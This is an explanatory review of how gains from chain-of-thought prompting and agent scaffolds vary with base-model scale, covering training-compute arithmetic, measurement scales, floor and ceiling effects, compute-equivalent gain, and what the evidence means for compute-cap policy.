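# How the gains from chain-of-thought and agent scaffolds depend on the scale of the base model

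## Models, training compute and the methods that add capability afterwards

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which developers fit to data in a long and expensive computation called the training run. After training, users can still improve the model's results by asking it to reason in steps before it answers, running it many times and keeping the best attempt, connecting it to a search engine, or placing it inside software that keeps it working on a task for hours. Researchers call such methods "post-training enhancements" ("enhancements" for short) or "inference-time methods", among other names. It is an open question whether enhancements help large models more or less than small ones.

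*Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025) compared a fixed workflow designed by experts with a framework that calls tools only when needed, testing both on a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. Switching from the workflow to the framework raised the small model's final success rate by 4.9 percentage points and the large model's by 2.3. The large model already repaired the syntax of 93% of functions under the workflow, which left the framework little to fix. The small model had plenty left to fix, and the framework raised its share of functions with correct syntax by 14 points, but the model could turn only part of that gain into working programs.

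A weak model has more room to improve but is less able to use chain-of-thought or a scaffold, and it is hard to predict which will matter more. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before running the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions, the most capable of the Anthropic models tested gained the most.

### Parameters and training compute

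*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large set of numbers, called parameters, whose arrangement is called the architecture. Most parameters are "weights", and people often use the two words interchangeably. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

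This first, long phase is pre-training. Developers then post-train the model in shorter rounds, teaching it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse certain requests. Many authors use "base model" only for the product of pre-training. Here it means the model that an enhancement is applied to, which has usually been post-trained as well.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It is a total, like the litres of fuel a journey uses, and not a speed. For a standard language model a simple rule gives a good estimate:

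training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the six by counting the operations per parameter for each training token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. To learn from the error, it then works backwards through the network and does two more calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on each parameter. The other finds how the error depends on the values that entered each layer, which is used to correct the layer before. These two calculations add four operations, for a total of six.

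OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 300 billion tokens. The web explainer *Compute FLOPs* calculates the training compute as 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Training GPT-3 in a week would therefore take about 1,700 of these chips. But chips in large training runs reach only 30 to 50% of their rated speed, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. The real number of chips would therefore be two to three times higher.

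Training compute has grown a great deal since GPT-3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Model counts*, the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over 300 times as much as GPT-3, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

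Running a finished model takes only the forward step, which uses about two operations per parameter per token. These operations are called inference compute. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a model the size of GPT-3 takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run used 900 million times as much. Most enhancements work by using more inference compute. Even if one increased it a hundredfold, a single answer would use only about one nine-millionth of the training compute, though the total across many users becomes large.

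When applying the rule of six to a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters process any given token, Epoch AI counts only those parameters. Definitions of training compute also differ in which phases of training they include. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) usually added only about 1% to the total. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The 1% figure dates from 2024, before reasoning models became common, and may no longer hold for models that go through extensive reinforcement learning.

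### Why size, compute and capability come apart

A model's size, the compute used to train it and its capability tend to rise together, but none of them determines the others.

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so training a small model on many tokens can take as much compute as training a large model on few. In 2025 the European Commission's experts examined eight reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. GPT-3's training compute falls inside that range, although it has at least 46 times as many parameters as any of them. By the rule of six, a model with 3.8 billion parameters would match GPT-3's compute after about 14 trillion tokens.

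Training compute affects capability through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More compute reliably lowers loss, in a regular relationship that researchers call a scaling law, and lower loss tends to bring better performance on actual tasks. Heim and Koessler stress that task performance does not improve smoothly as loss falls. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities arrive in jumps, or appear to, depending on how finely researchers measure them. Within one family of models, trained in the same way at different sizes, compute predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI finds the prediction weaker across models that differ in data or training method, though a correlation remains.

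Over time, better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend holds, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from two years earlier. This is why a newer, smaller model can outperform an older one trained with several times as much compute.

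Few experiments vary training compute directly. The code-translation comparison above varied the number of parameters, and *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten models by their scores on a coding index. A finding that weaker models gain more from a method is evidence about training compute only if those models were also trained with less compute, which may well be false when the models come from different years.

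### Methods that leave the weights frozen

A model's weights are frozen if nobody changes any of its parameters after training. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) studied why a frozen model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware, failed at tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. Mostly it failed to log in, planned badly, or sent requests in a format that the apps did not accept. The researchers then built software around the model to deal with those errors. This changed the text that the model received, the number of times it ran, and what the software did with its output, while the weights stayed the same.

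Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) still counted it as a post-training enhancement, which they defined as a technique applied after a model's initial training. They found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training cost. Below, "enhancement" means a technique that leaves the weights unchanged, unless the text states otherwise, because this narrower sense separates what training provides from what comes later.

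The simplest enhancement is chain-of-thought prompting. The user asks the model to work "step by step", or shows it a few solved examples with the working written out. A model generates each token from all the text so far, so it can use earlier steps in later ones. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation for each answer and a place to keep intermediate results.

Reasoning models take the same idea further. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to write long chains of thought without being asked. This training changes the weights, so it is not an enhancement in the narrow sense. Afterwards, though, users can often change how long the model reasons, which does not alter the weights.

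Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so a second run on the same question can give a different answer. In repeated sampling, a user collects many answers and either takes the most common one or uses a verifier (a test, a program or another model that judges whether an answer is right) to choose among them. Search methods apply the same selection to partial solutions. The model proposes several next steps, and the search method scores them and continues from the most promising.

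In self-correction, the model criticises its own answer and revises it. How well this works depends largely on what information the model has. A failed software test provides new information, but a model that is simply told to check again has only the judgement that produced its first answer.

Tools handle tasks the model does poorly or cannot do, such as doing exact arithmetic, looking up recent facts or running code. The model writes a request in a set format, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text.

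A scaffold is the software that connects these pieces. Many researchers call it a harness, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) defines as the prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic around a model. Some authors use "harness" and "scaffold" for separate layers, but one word is enough for most purposes. A model in a scaffold is an agent. In a coding agent, the scaffold sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the text, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches its step limit. Hu and colleagues allowed 250 steps per task on two of their three benchmarks.

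Scaffolds vary widely in how much they add to this loop. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, with OpenCode, a full product that manages files, tools and context itself. They also built components to test one at a time. One keeps a short task list and reminds the model to update it. Another shortens long histories by moving oversized outputs into files, leaving a brief preview in the prompt, and summarising older material if the text still grows too long.

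The last enhancement is a team of agents, in which several copies of a model, or several different models, divide the work. In Hu and colleagues' version, a parent agent hands part of a task to a subagent, which starts with an empty history and a restricted set of tools and sends back a structured report. This keeps clutter out of the parent's history, but coordination between the agents uses tokens and creates new chances for error.

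### Why the direction matters for policy

Several governments have written training compute into law or policy, but Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that these rules do not address inference. Most set thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting. Some proposals would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four, with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. One of these, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and it expressly excludes prompting from the methods used to create frontier models. Under these definitions, putting a finished model into a better scaffold is not a training run. Davidson and colleagues add that many more people can do this than could train a frontier model.

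How serious this gap is depends on how the gain from an enhancement varies with scale. Suppose a model trained under a cap scores 30 on a test, and a larger model that the cap forbids would score 60. If a scaffold adds 5 points to the smaller model and 15 to the larger one, it is a complement to scale. The difference between their scores grows from 30 points to 40, so the cap holds back more than it appears to. If the scaffold adds 15 points to the smaller model and 5 to the larger one, it is a substitute for scale, and users of the permitted model recover part of what the cap was meant to withhold. The scaffold improves the permitted model in both cases, so a cap on training does not fix that model's capability.

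Governance writers differ on how much of an agent's capability they attribute to its scaffold. Ansari describes models of modest ability that become powerful agents inside a scaffold, and places the capability in the scaffolding "as much as the model". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the surrounding software necessary but not sufficient, because a competent agent also depends on the language model's capability. These statements could both be true of the same system, and neither shows whether the gain from scaffolding grows or shrinks as models get larger.

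*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) states the strongest form of the worry, that enough inference compute might lift a model from below a training threshold to the level of models above it. It also notes that many techniques for using more inference compute plateau, after which adding more achieves little. Scher and colleagues accept that their own proposal faces this risk. They say that an innovation that made much better use of inference could undermine the agreement with little warning, and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than controls on training.

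## How to tell whether a gain grows with scale

To decide whether an enhancement is a complement to scale or a substitute for it, one needs four scores: a weak model's and a strong model's, each with the enhancement and without it. The test is a difference of differences:

(strong with − strong without) − (weak with − weak without)

A positive result indicates a complement, and a negative one a substitute.

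Each gain should be reported with its sign, because an enhancement can also do harm. Starace mainly reported the accuracy of a model's best scaffold minus that of its worst, which doesn't show whether a scaffold helped or harmed. The test was GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing and file reading. On the easier questions, after Starace removed runs spoiled by a software fault, the gap was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of three Anthropic models, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. Haiku's gap was large because a scaffold that writes a full plan before acting lowered its accuracy to about 23%, well below its score with the other two scaffolds. A scaffold that harms the weak model and barely affects the strong one has a positive difference of differences, so it is a complement, even though the shrinking gap makes it look like a substitute.

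### The sign depends on the measure

Suppose an enhancement takes a weak model from 20% to 40% on some test and a strong model from 80% to 95%.

| Measure of the gain | Weak model | Strong model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 | Substitute |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 75% | Complement |
| Log-odds | 0.98 | 1.56 | Complement |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure. A model succeeds four times for each failure at 80% and nineteen times at 95%, so the strong model's gain is ln 19 − ln 4, or 1.56.

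All three measures are legitimate. Percentage points suit someone who counts finished tasks, while the share of errors removed suits someone who has to deal with each failure. Log-odds are more closely related to training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) builds on earlier findings that, within one family of models, the log-odds of success rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

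Economists have the same problem when they compare how two groups change after a policy. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), trends that are parallel in levels are generally not parallel in logarithms. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) gives the conditions under which the choice doesn't matter.

When a comparison has only four scores, the strong model starts higher and both models improve, there is always a measurement scale on which the weak model gained more, because we can stretch the part of the range that only the weak model crossed. The verdict is therefore "complement" on every scale only if the strong model improves and the weak one does not. It is "substitute" on every scale only if the weak model improves and either catches up with the strong one or the strong one gains nothing. Most published comparisons meet neither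 condition, so their verdicts depend on the measurement scale.

### Floors, ceilings and apparent jumps

A model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect can hide a weak model's gain. If an enhancement helps the model complete four steps of a seven-step task instead of one, the model still scores zero on a test that counts only finished tasks. In Starace's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 correctly answered all the harder questions with attached documents in the simplest scaffold, so planning could not raise their scores on those questions, though there were only ten.

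Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, show how floors and ceilings in the scores can create a trend. They ran five scaffolds, one of them their own, on four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and gave the files each run left behind a score from 0 to 1. Depending on the statistic, the effect of the scaffold seemed to rise with model size, fall with it or peak at an intermediate size.

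The spread between the best and worst scaffold grew from 0.65 at the smallest model size to 0.78 at the largest. But one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, ends a run when the model keeps replying in the wrong format, and most of its runs ended that way at three of the four sizes. Its scores stayed very low while the other scaffolds improved. With mini-SWE-agent excluded, the spread barely grew with model size.

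The lead of Wang and Huang's scaffold over a rival called goose halved from 0.52 to 0.26, but this apparent fall was partly a ceiling effect. At the largest size, both scaffolds had perfect scores on six of the fifteen tasks in the comparison, and on the other nine the lead was still 0.44. The peak, at 3.7 billion parameters, was in the only model from a different family. The rise and fall in the lead over goose were also within the margin of error across the four sizes, and Wang and Huang conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether the lead grows or shrinks with scale.

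Scoring rules can also turn steady progress into a jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. If a test accepts an answer only when all five of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

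The same arithmetic can make an enhancement look like a complement. If the enhancement adds 0.1 to p for every model, a model with a starting p of 0.5 gains 5 points on the test, while one with a starting p of 0.8 gains 26.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, multiple-choice grading and exact match. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many tokens would need correcting, performance improved smoothly with scale instead of jumping. When they added test questions, some small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to do better than chance.

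Some jumps remain even under a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models at successive points in training by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and performance still began to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models with different random starting points, and their results still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure. A claim that an enhancement starts working only above some size is therefore more credible if it holds when the measure changes. It also needs data from enough models. When Ruan and colleagues used dozens of models, four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves.

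### Compute-equivalent gain

A cap limits training compute, so it helps to express gains in terms of training compute. Davidson and colleagues do this with the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the score of a model trained with compute C when it uses the enhancement, then estimate C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. This definition assumes that both models are trained efficiently, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts of training compute that reach the score with and without the enhancement.

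In a hypothetical family of models, the ratio of successes to failures quadruples with every tenfold increase in training compute. The models' scores form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The table shows what a 10-point gain is worth at four places on the curve.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score without enhancement | Score with enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain |
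|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 6% | 16% | 6.3 |
| 10²³ | 20% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 90% | 3.8 |

The model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50%, and the enhancement raises it to 60%. Without the enhancement, the curve of score against training compute reaches 60% at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the enhancement is equivalent to about twice the training compute, a gain of 2. The same 10 points would be a larger gain near either end of the curve, where extra compute raises the score more slowly.

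The earlier example also fits this curve. The weak model, at 10²³ FLOP, goes from 20% to 40%, which is equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 5. The strong model, at 10²⁵ FLOP, goes from 80% to 95%, which is equivalent to multiplying its training compute by 13. The enhancement looks like a substitute for scale when measured in percentage points, because the gain falls from 20 to 15, but it is a complement when measured in training compute.

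On a curve of this shape, compute-equivalent gain always agrees with log-odds, but real curves may flatten sooner. If faulty questions keep every unenhanced model below 95%, no amount of training compute can raise an unenhanced model to the strong model's enhanced score, so the strong model's compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

A single figure for an enhancement also doesn't show whether the gain changes with scale. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the method, often only as a lower bound, and left open how the gains vary with training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from improvements in training algorithms as a function of compute, so any one multiplier is the gain at one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the possibilities with a straight line relating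 capability to the logarithm of training compute. An improvement that raises the whole line equally saves the same factor of compute at every scale, while one that makes the line steeper saves a larger factor at larger scales. Enhancements can be plotted in the same way.

Plotting a gain against training compute requires knowing how much compute went into each model, which many developers do not disclose. Ruan and colleagues instead use a model's scores on standard tests to estimate how much compute a model from Meta's Llama-2 family would have needed to be as capable. They can then fit one curve to scores without an enhancement and another to scores with it, using models from many families. But the horizontal axis then measures capability, which may not track the compute a developer used.

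### What else differs between the models

The stronger model in a comparison is often also newer. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, Hu and colleagues compared OpenHands, a full-featured scaffold, with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. OpenHands' advantage fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These are successive releases, so better data or more practice with tools during post-training could explain the drop just as well as training compute. Starace's three Anthropic models also differed in both version and tier.

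Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can hide a gain. A strong model that has memorised the answers can get them right without a scaffold, so the scaffold adds less and looks like a substitute. The answers to Starace's GAIA questions are public. Starace argues that memorisation cannot have dominated the results, since the choice of scaffold changed the scores, but it could still have affected some models more than others.

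An enhanced run often uses more inference compute than its baseline. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies of teams of agents. The team beat a single answer from one model in 123 paired comparisons. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the baseline instead combined several independent answers, for example by a vote, although most of those 53 leads had been within the noise. *PACE* proposes that a method be credited with a gain only if the baseline uses at least as much of the resource in question, and that a gain be ruled out if a baseline using no more than the method does as well. Unequal budgets distort a comparison across scale whenever extra attempts help weak and strong models by different amounts.

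A simple scaffold can use more compute than a more elaborate one. On Starace's harder questions, the simplest scaffold made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the two structured ones, and it also wrote more text. But it had different tools, so its scores reflect both its tools and its structure.

A scaffold may also suit the models its developers designed it for. Wang and Huang wrote theirs for models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, while two of the scaffolds they compared it with were products designed around much stronger models. But a scaffold from a model's own developer is not always the best one for it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested models from five families, each in a scaffold associated with its family and in Inspect, a general evaluation framework. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its family's scaffold than in Inspect, GLM's scored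 6.8 points lower, and the other three showed no clear difference. Using one standard scaffold for every model does not remove the problem, because its design choices still interact with each model's properties, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues.

### What a clean experiment would look like

A clean experiment would vary only training compute and the enhancement. The models would come from one family, with the same data and post-training recipe at every size. The experiment would need at least three sizes, and preferably more, because with only two you can't detect a gain that peaks at a middle size. Wang and Huang would want either two or more families at every size or a trend measured strictly within one family. They also ask for tasks on which the largest model scores below the maximum and every baseline scores above the floor. The questions should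 be unpublished, and partial credit would help to show progress near the floor.

The test also needs many questions, since a difference of differences carries the sampling error of four scores. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on compliance with banking rules, using 156 cases for each model-scaffold pairing. The scaffold clearly affected compliance for two of the models and had no detectable effect on another, but the test for whether its effect varied between models was inconclusive (p = 0.07). When four scores near 90% each come from 156 separate cases, their difference of differences is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Cutting that to 3 points would take about 1,500 cases per score, or fewer if every pairing is tested on the same cases.

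Researchers can use the same scaffold for every model, which shows how well that scaffold transfers, or spend equal effort tuning one for each model, which comes closer to showing the most each model can achieve. Tuning is more relevant when studying a cap on training compute, because people limited to smaller models would build scaffolds to suit those models.

Researchers must also decide whether to give models of different sizes the same number of tokens, to compare them on equal amounts of reasoning, or the same compute, to compare what each can do with the same hardware. With the same compute, a model with a tenth of the parameters can generate about ten times as many tokens.

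## Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They placed a few solved examples before each question, eight of them for most of the mathematics tests. Each baseline example gave a question and its answer. The chain-of-thought version added a few sentences of working between the two, and the models then wrote similar working for the new question. The researchers used the same examples for every model, so they did not tune the prompt to any one model size.

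"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested models with about 350 million to 540 billion parameters. One test was GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve. Google's PaLM models scored as follows.

| PaLM parameters | Direct answer | With chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
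| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Chain of thought complements scale here. The largest model improved and the smallest did not, so this conclusion holds however the gains are measured. The largest model also gained more than the middle one in points, in log-odds and in the share of errors removed. The comparison varied the number of parameters, and Wei and colleagues caution that model scale is often conflated with other factors, such as the amount of training compute.

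### Where the gains begin

Wei and colleagues claim in their main text that chain of thought improves performance only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Their results don't support a threshold that high, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K. Their milder claim in an appendix, that chain of thought hurts most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, fits the data better. All seven models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse on GSM8K with chain of thought, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. All the larger models did better, although the 20-billion-parameter UL2 gained only 0.3 points.

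The number of parameters is also a poor guide to where the gains begin. The 68-billion-parameter model from LaMDA, an older Google family, was slightly larger than the middle PaLM model, but it gained 2.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 20.3 for the PaLM model. The GPT-3 models in the experiment don't help locate a threshold, because none had between roughly 7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The model size at which chain-of-thought prompting starts to help also depends on the task. On MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems, even the smallest PaLM improved, from 4.2% to 15.8% accuracy. The middle model rose from 7.3% to 73.7% and the largest from 42.2% to 94.7%. The middle model gained the most percentage points because the largest could already solve many of the problems without writing out its reasoning. The middle model also gained more in log-odds (3.6, versus 3.2 for the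 largest), but chain-of-thought removed a larger share of the largest model's errors (91%, versus 72% for the middle model).

### Why a chain needs reliable steps

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought prompting helped by giving the model useful intermediate results to build on. A chain also gives the model more computation before it answers, which might be expected to help any model. To test the effect of computation alone, they had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The largest LaMDA model scored 6.4% on GSM8K with dots, 6.5% with a direct answer and 14.3% with a real chain. It scored 6.1% when it wrote the reasoning after the answer.

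Wei and colleagues report that small models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought, which led to lower scores than answering directly. The models were weak at arithmetic and often failed to apply a pattern from the examples to new symbols. Some repeated themselves or never reached an answer that could be scored.

The arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to five-token answers also explains why chains of thought have something like a threshold. If a problem takes n independent steps, each right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the answer, the chain is right with probability pⁿ. With eight steps, a model succeeds 6% of the time if p = 0.7, 43% if p = 0.9, and 92% if p = 0.99. A small relative increase in p produces a relative increase about n times as large in the success rate.

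The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy of direct answers, which also rises with scale. The direct-answer scores in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Chance that a step is right | Eight-step chain | Direct answer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 5% | −3 |
| 0.7 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 43% | 12% | +31 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 40% | +52 |
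| 0.999 | 99% | 85% | +14 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowers the weakest model's accuracy, because eight unreliable steps are less likely to reach the right answer than one guess. As models get stronger, their steps become more reliable and the gain grows, then shrinks once they can answer most questions directly. Chain of thought can therefore complement model strength in weaker models and substitute for it in stronger ones.

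The formula also shows why chain-of-thought prompting doesn't begin to work at a single model size. To solve half of all problems, a model needs p = 0.71 if the problems take two steps, 0.92 if they take eight and 0.97 if they take 24. Chain-of-thought prompting may therefore improve a model's results on short problems but worsen them on long ones.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. Wei and colleagues tested whether models could join the last letters of the words in a name, using two-word names in the prompt's examples and then testing longer ones. The middle PaLM model got about 85% of two-word names right. If each word were an independent step, that would imply p = 0.92 and a score of 72% on four-word names, but the model scored 13%. The largest model fell from about 99% to 63%, while the formula predicts 98%. Steps evidently become less reliable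 when a problem is longer than the examples.

Errors that occur together have the opposite effect. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the middle-sized PaLM model and found that 20 came from misunderstanding the question. A model that misread one problem in ten, got every step of it wrong, and made no other mistakes would solve 90% of the problems. On average, 90% of its steps would be right, for which the formula gives a success rate of only 43% over eight steps. A model may also notice a mistake and repair it, which the formula does not account for.

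### Predicting the gain from capability

If the gain depends on how reliable a model's steps are, a measure of capability should predict it better than size does. Ruan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, using their capability scale built from standard benchmarks. They fitted their curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model, and then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Capability predicted scores more accurately than parameter count or training compute did, both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. When newer models came out, the predictions published in advance were reasonably accurate, though those for direct answers were somewhat off.

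The gap between the two curves widened as models became more capable, so chain of thought complemented capability over the range Ruan and colleagues studied. They also looked at self-consistency, in which a model writes several chains and takes the most common answer. Its benefit rose much less steeply with capability than the benefit of chain of thought. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and HumanEval, a programming test, carried much more weight in predicting performance with chain of thought than without it. Progress in commonsense reasoning did not necessarily widen the gap between the curves.

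Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, examined the reasoning steps themselves. The model had to track four letters in four boxes while pairs of boxes swapped places between two and 24 times. Because every intermediate arrangement is known, a program can check each step. Xin also replaced one arrangement in the middle of a solution with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the remaining steps and the answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was relying on the written steps.

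The study covered 25 open-weight models and checkpoints, including five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The table gives results for the post-trained Qwen3 models. "Steps correct" is the share of solutions with no error up to the point chosen for the edit.

| Qwen3 parameters | Steps correct | Accuracy on 24 swaps, with chain | Followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23% | 3% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 93% | 45% | 85% |
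| 4 billion | 96% | 85% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 89% | 69% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

As the formula predicts, small differences in per-step accuracy (p) lead to large differences in accuracy over long chains. Over 24 independent steps, an overall accuracy of 45% corresponds to p = 0.967, and 85% corresponds to p = 0.993. Without a chain, even the best models did no better than chance (about 4%) on problems with four or more swaps. The gain from chain-of-thought on long problems therefore rose from zero in the smallest model to about 96 points in the largest, with a dip at 8 billion parameters.

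On problems with only two swaps, the largest model answered 58% correctly without a chain of thought and 100% with one. This 42-point gain was less than half its gain on long problems. Gains start to shrink at the largest scales because the model can solve more problems without a chain, not because it has become worse at using one.

Across all 25 models, reliance on the chain correlated with step accuracy at 0.99. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 4-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 family were about equally accurate, and both followed the edit 85% of the time. Size still had some effect of its own. When Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps were right, reliance rose with size among the more capable models (a rank correlation of 0.80). The smallest Qwen3 model followed the edit in only 44% of such cases, so a small model sometimes fails to use even a correct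 chain.

No model in the breakdown repaired the false arrangement more than 6% of the time, which is consistent with the assumption behind pⁿ that a single error makes the final answer wrong. Models may recover from errors more easily in mathematics. Xin cites an experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) in which larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones when errors were inserted into the models' working. A model can recompute a false sum from numbers still in the question, but it can correct a false arrangement of boxes only by redoing every earlier swap. pⁿ therefore probably underestimates the accuracy of strong models on mathematics. Xin's evidence comes from one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it supports the mechanism more strongly than it supports any estimate of the gain elsewhere.

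### Strong models and tasks that need no chain

By 2025, asking a strong model to think step by step helped much less than it had in 2022. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight commercial models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer without any explanation, asking each question 25 times under each condition.

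Average accuracy rose by 4.4% to 13.5% among the five ordinary models. Among the three reasoning models, it rose by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but fell by 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction also made the reasoning models take 20 to 80% longer.

A reasoning model works through the problem whether or not the user asks, so testing a chain-of-thought prompt on it measures only what the prompt adds to reasoning the model already does. Meincke and colleagues found that many ordinary models also write out some reasoning by default. Developers have moved much of the gain from the prompt into training, where a test of the prompt no longer captures it. A small gain from the prompt therefore does not show that reasoning stops being useful as models improve. How much models of different sizes gain from being trained to reason at greater length is a separate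 question.

The gain also did not fall steadily as capability rose among the ordinary models. GPT-4o-mini, a lighter version of GPT-4o, had the smallest gain, which was not statistically significant. The experiment provides little evidence about scale because the models came from different developers and their training compute is mostly undisclosed.

Chains also made some models less consistent. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions a model answered correctly on all 25 attempts. With chains, this number rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that chains help with hard questions while introducing occasional errors on easy ones. Such errors are to be expected when the direct answer is already reliable, since each extra step can introduce a mistake.

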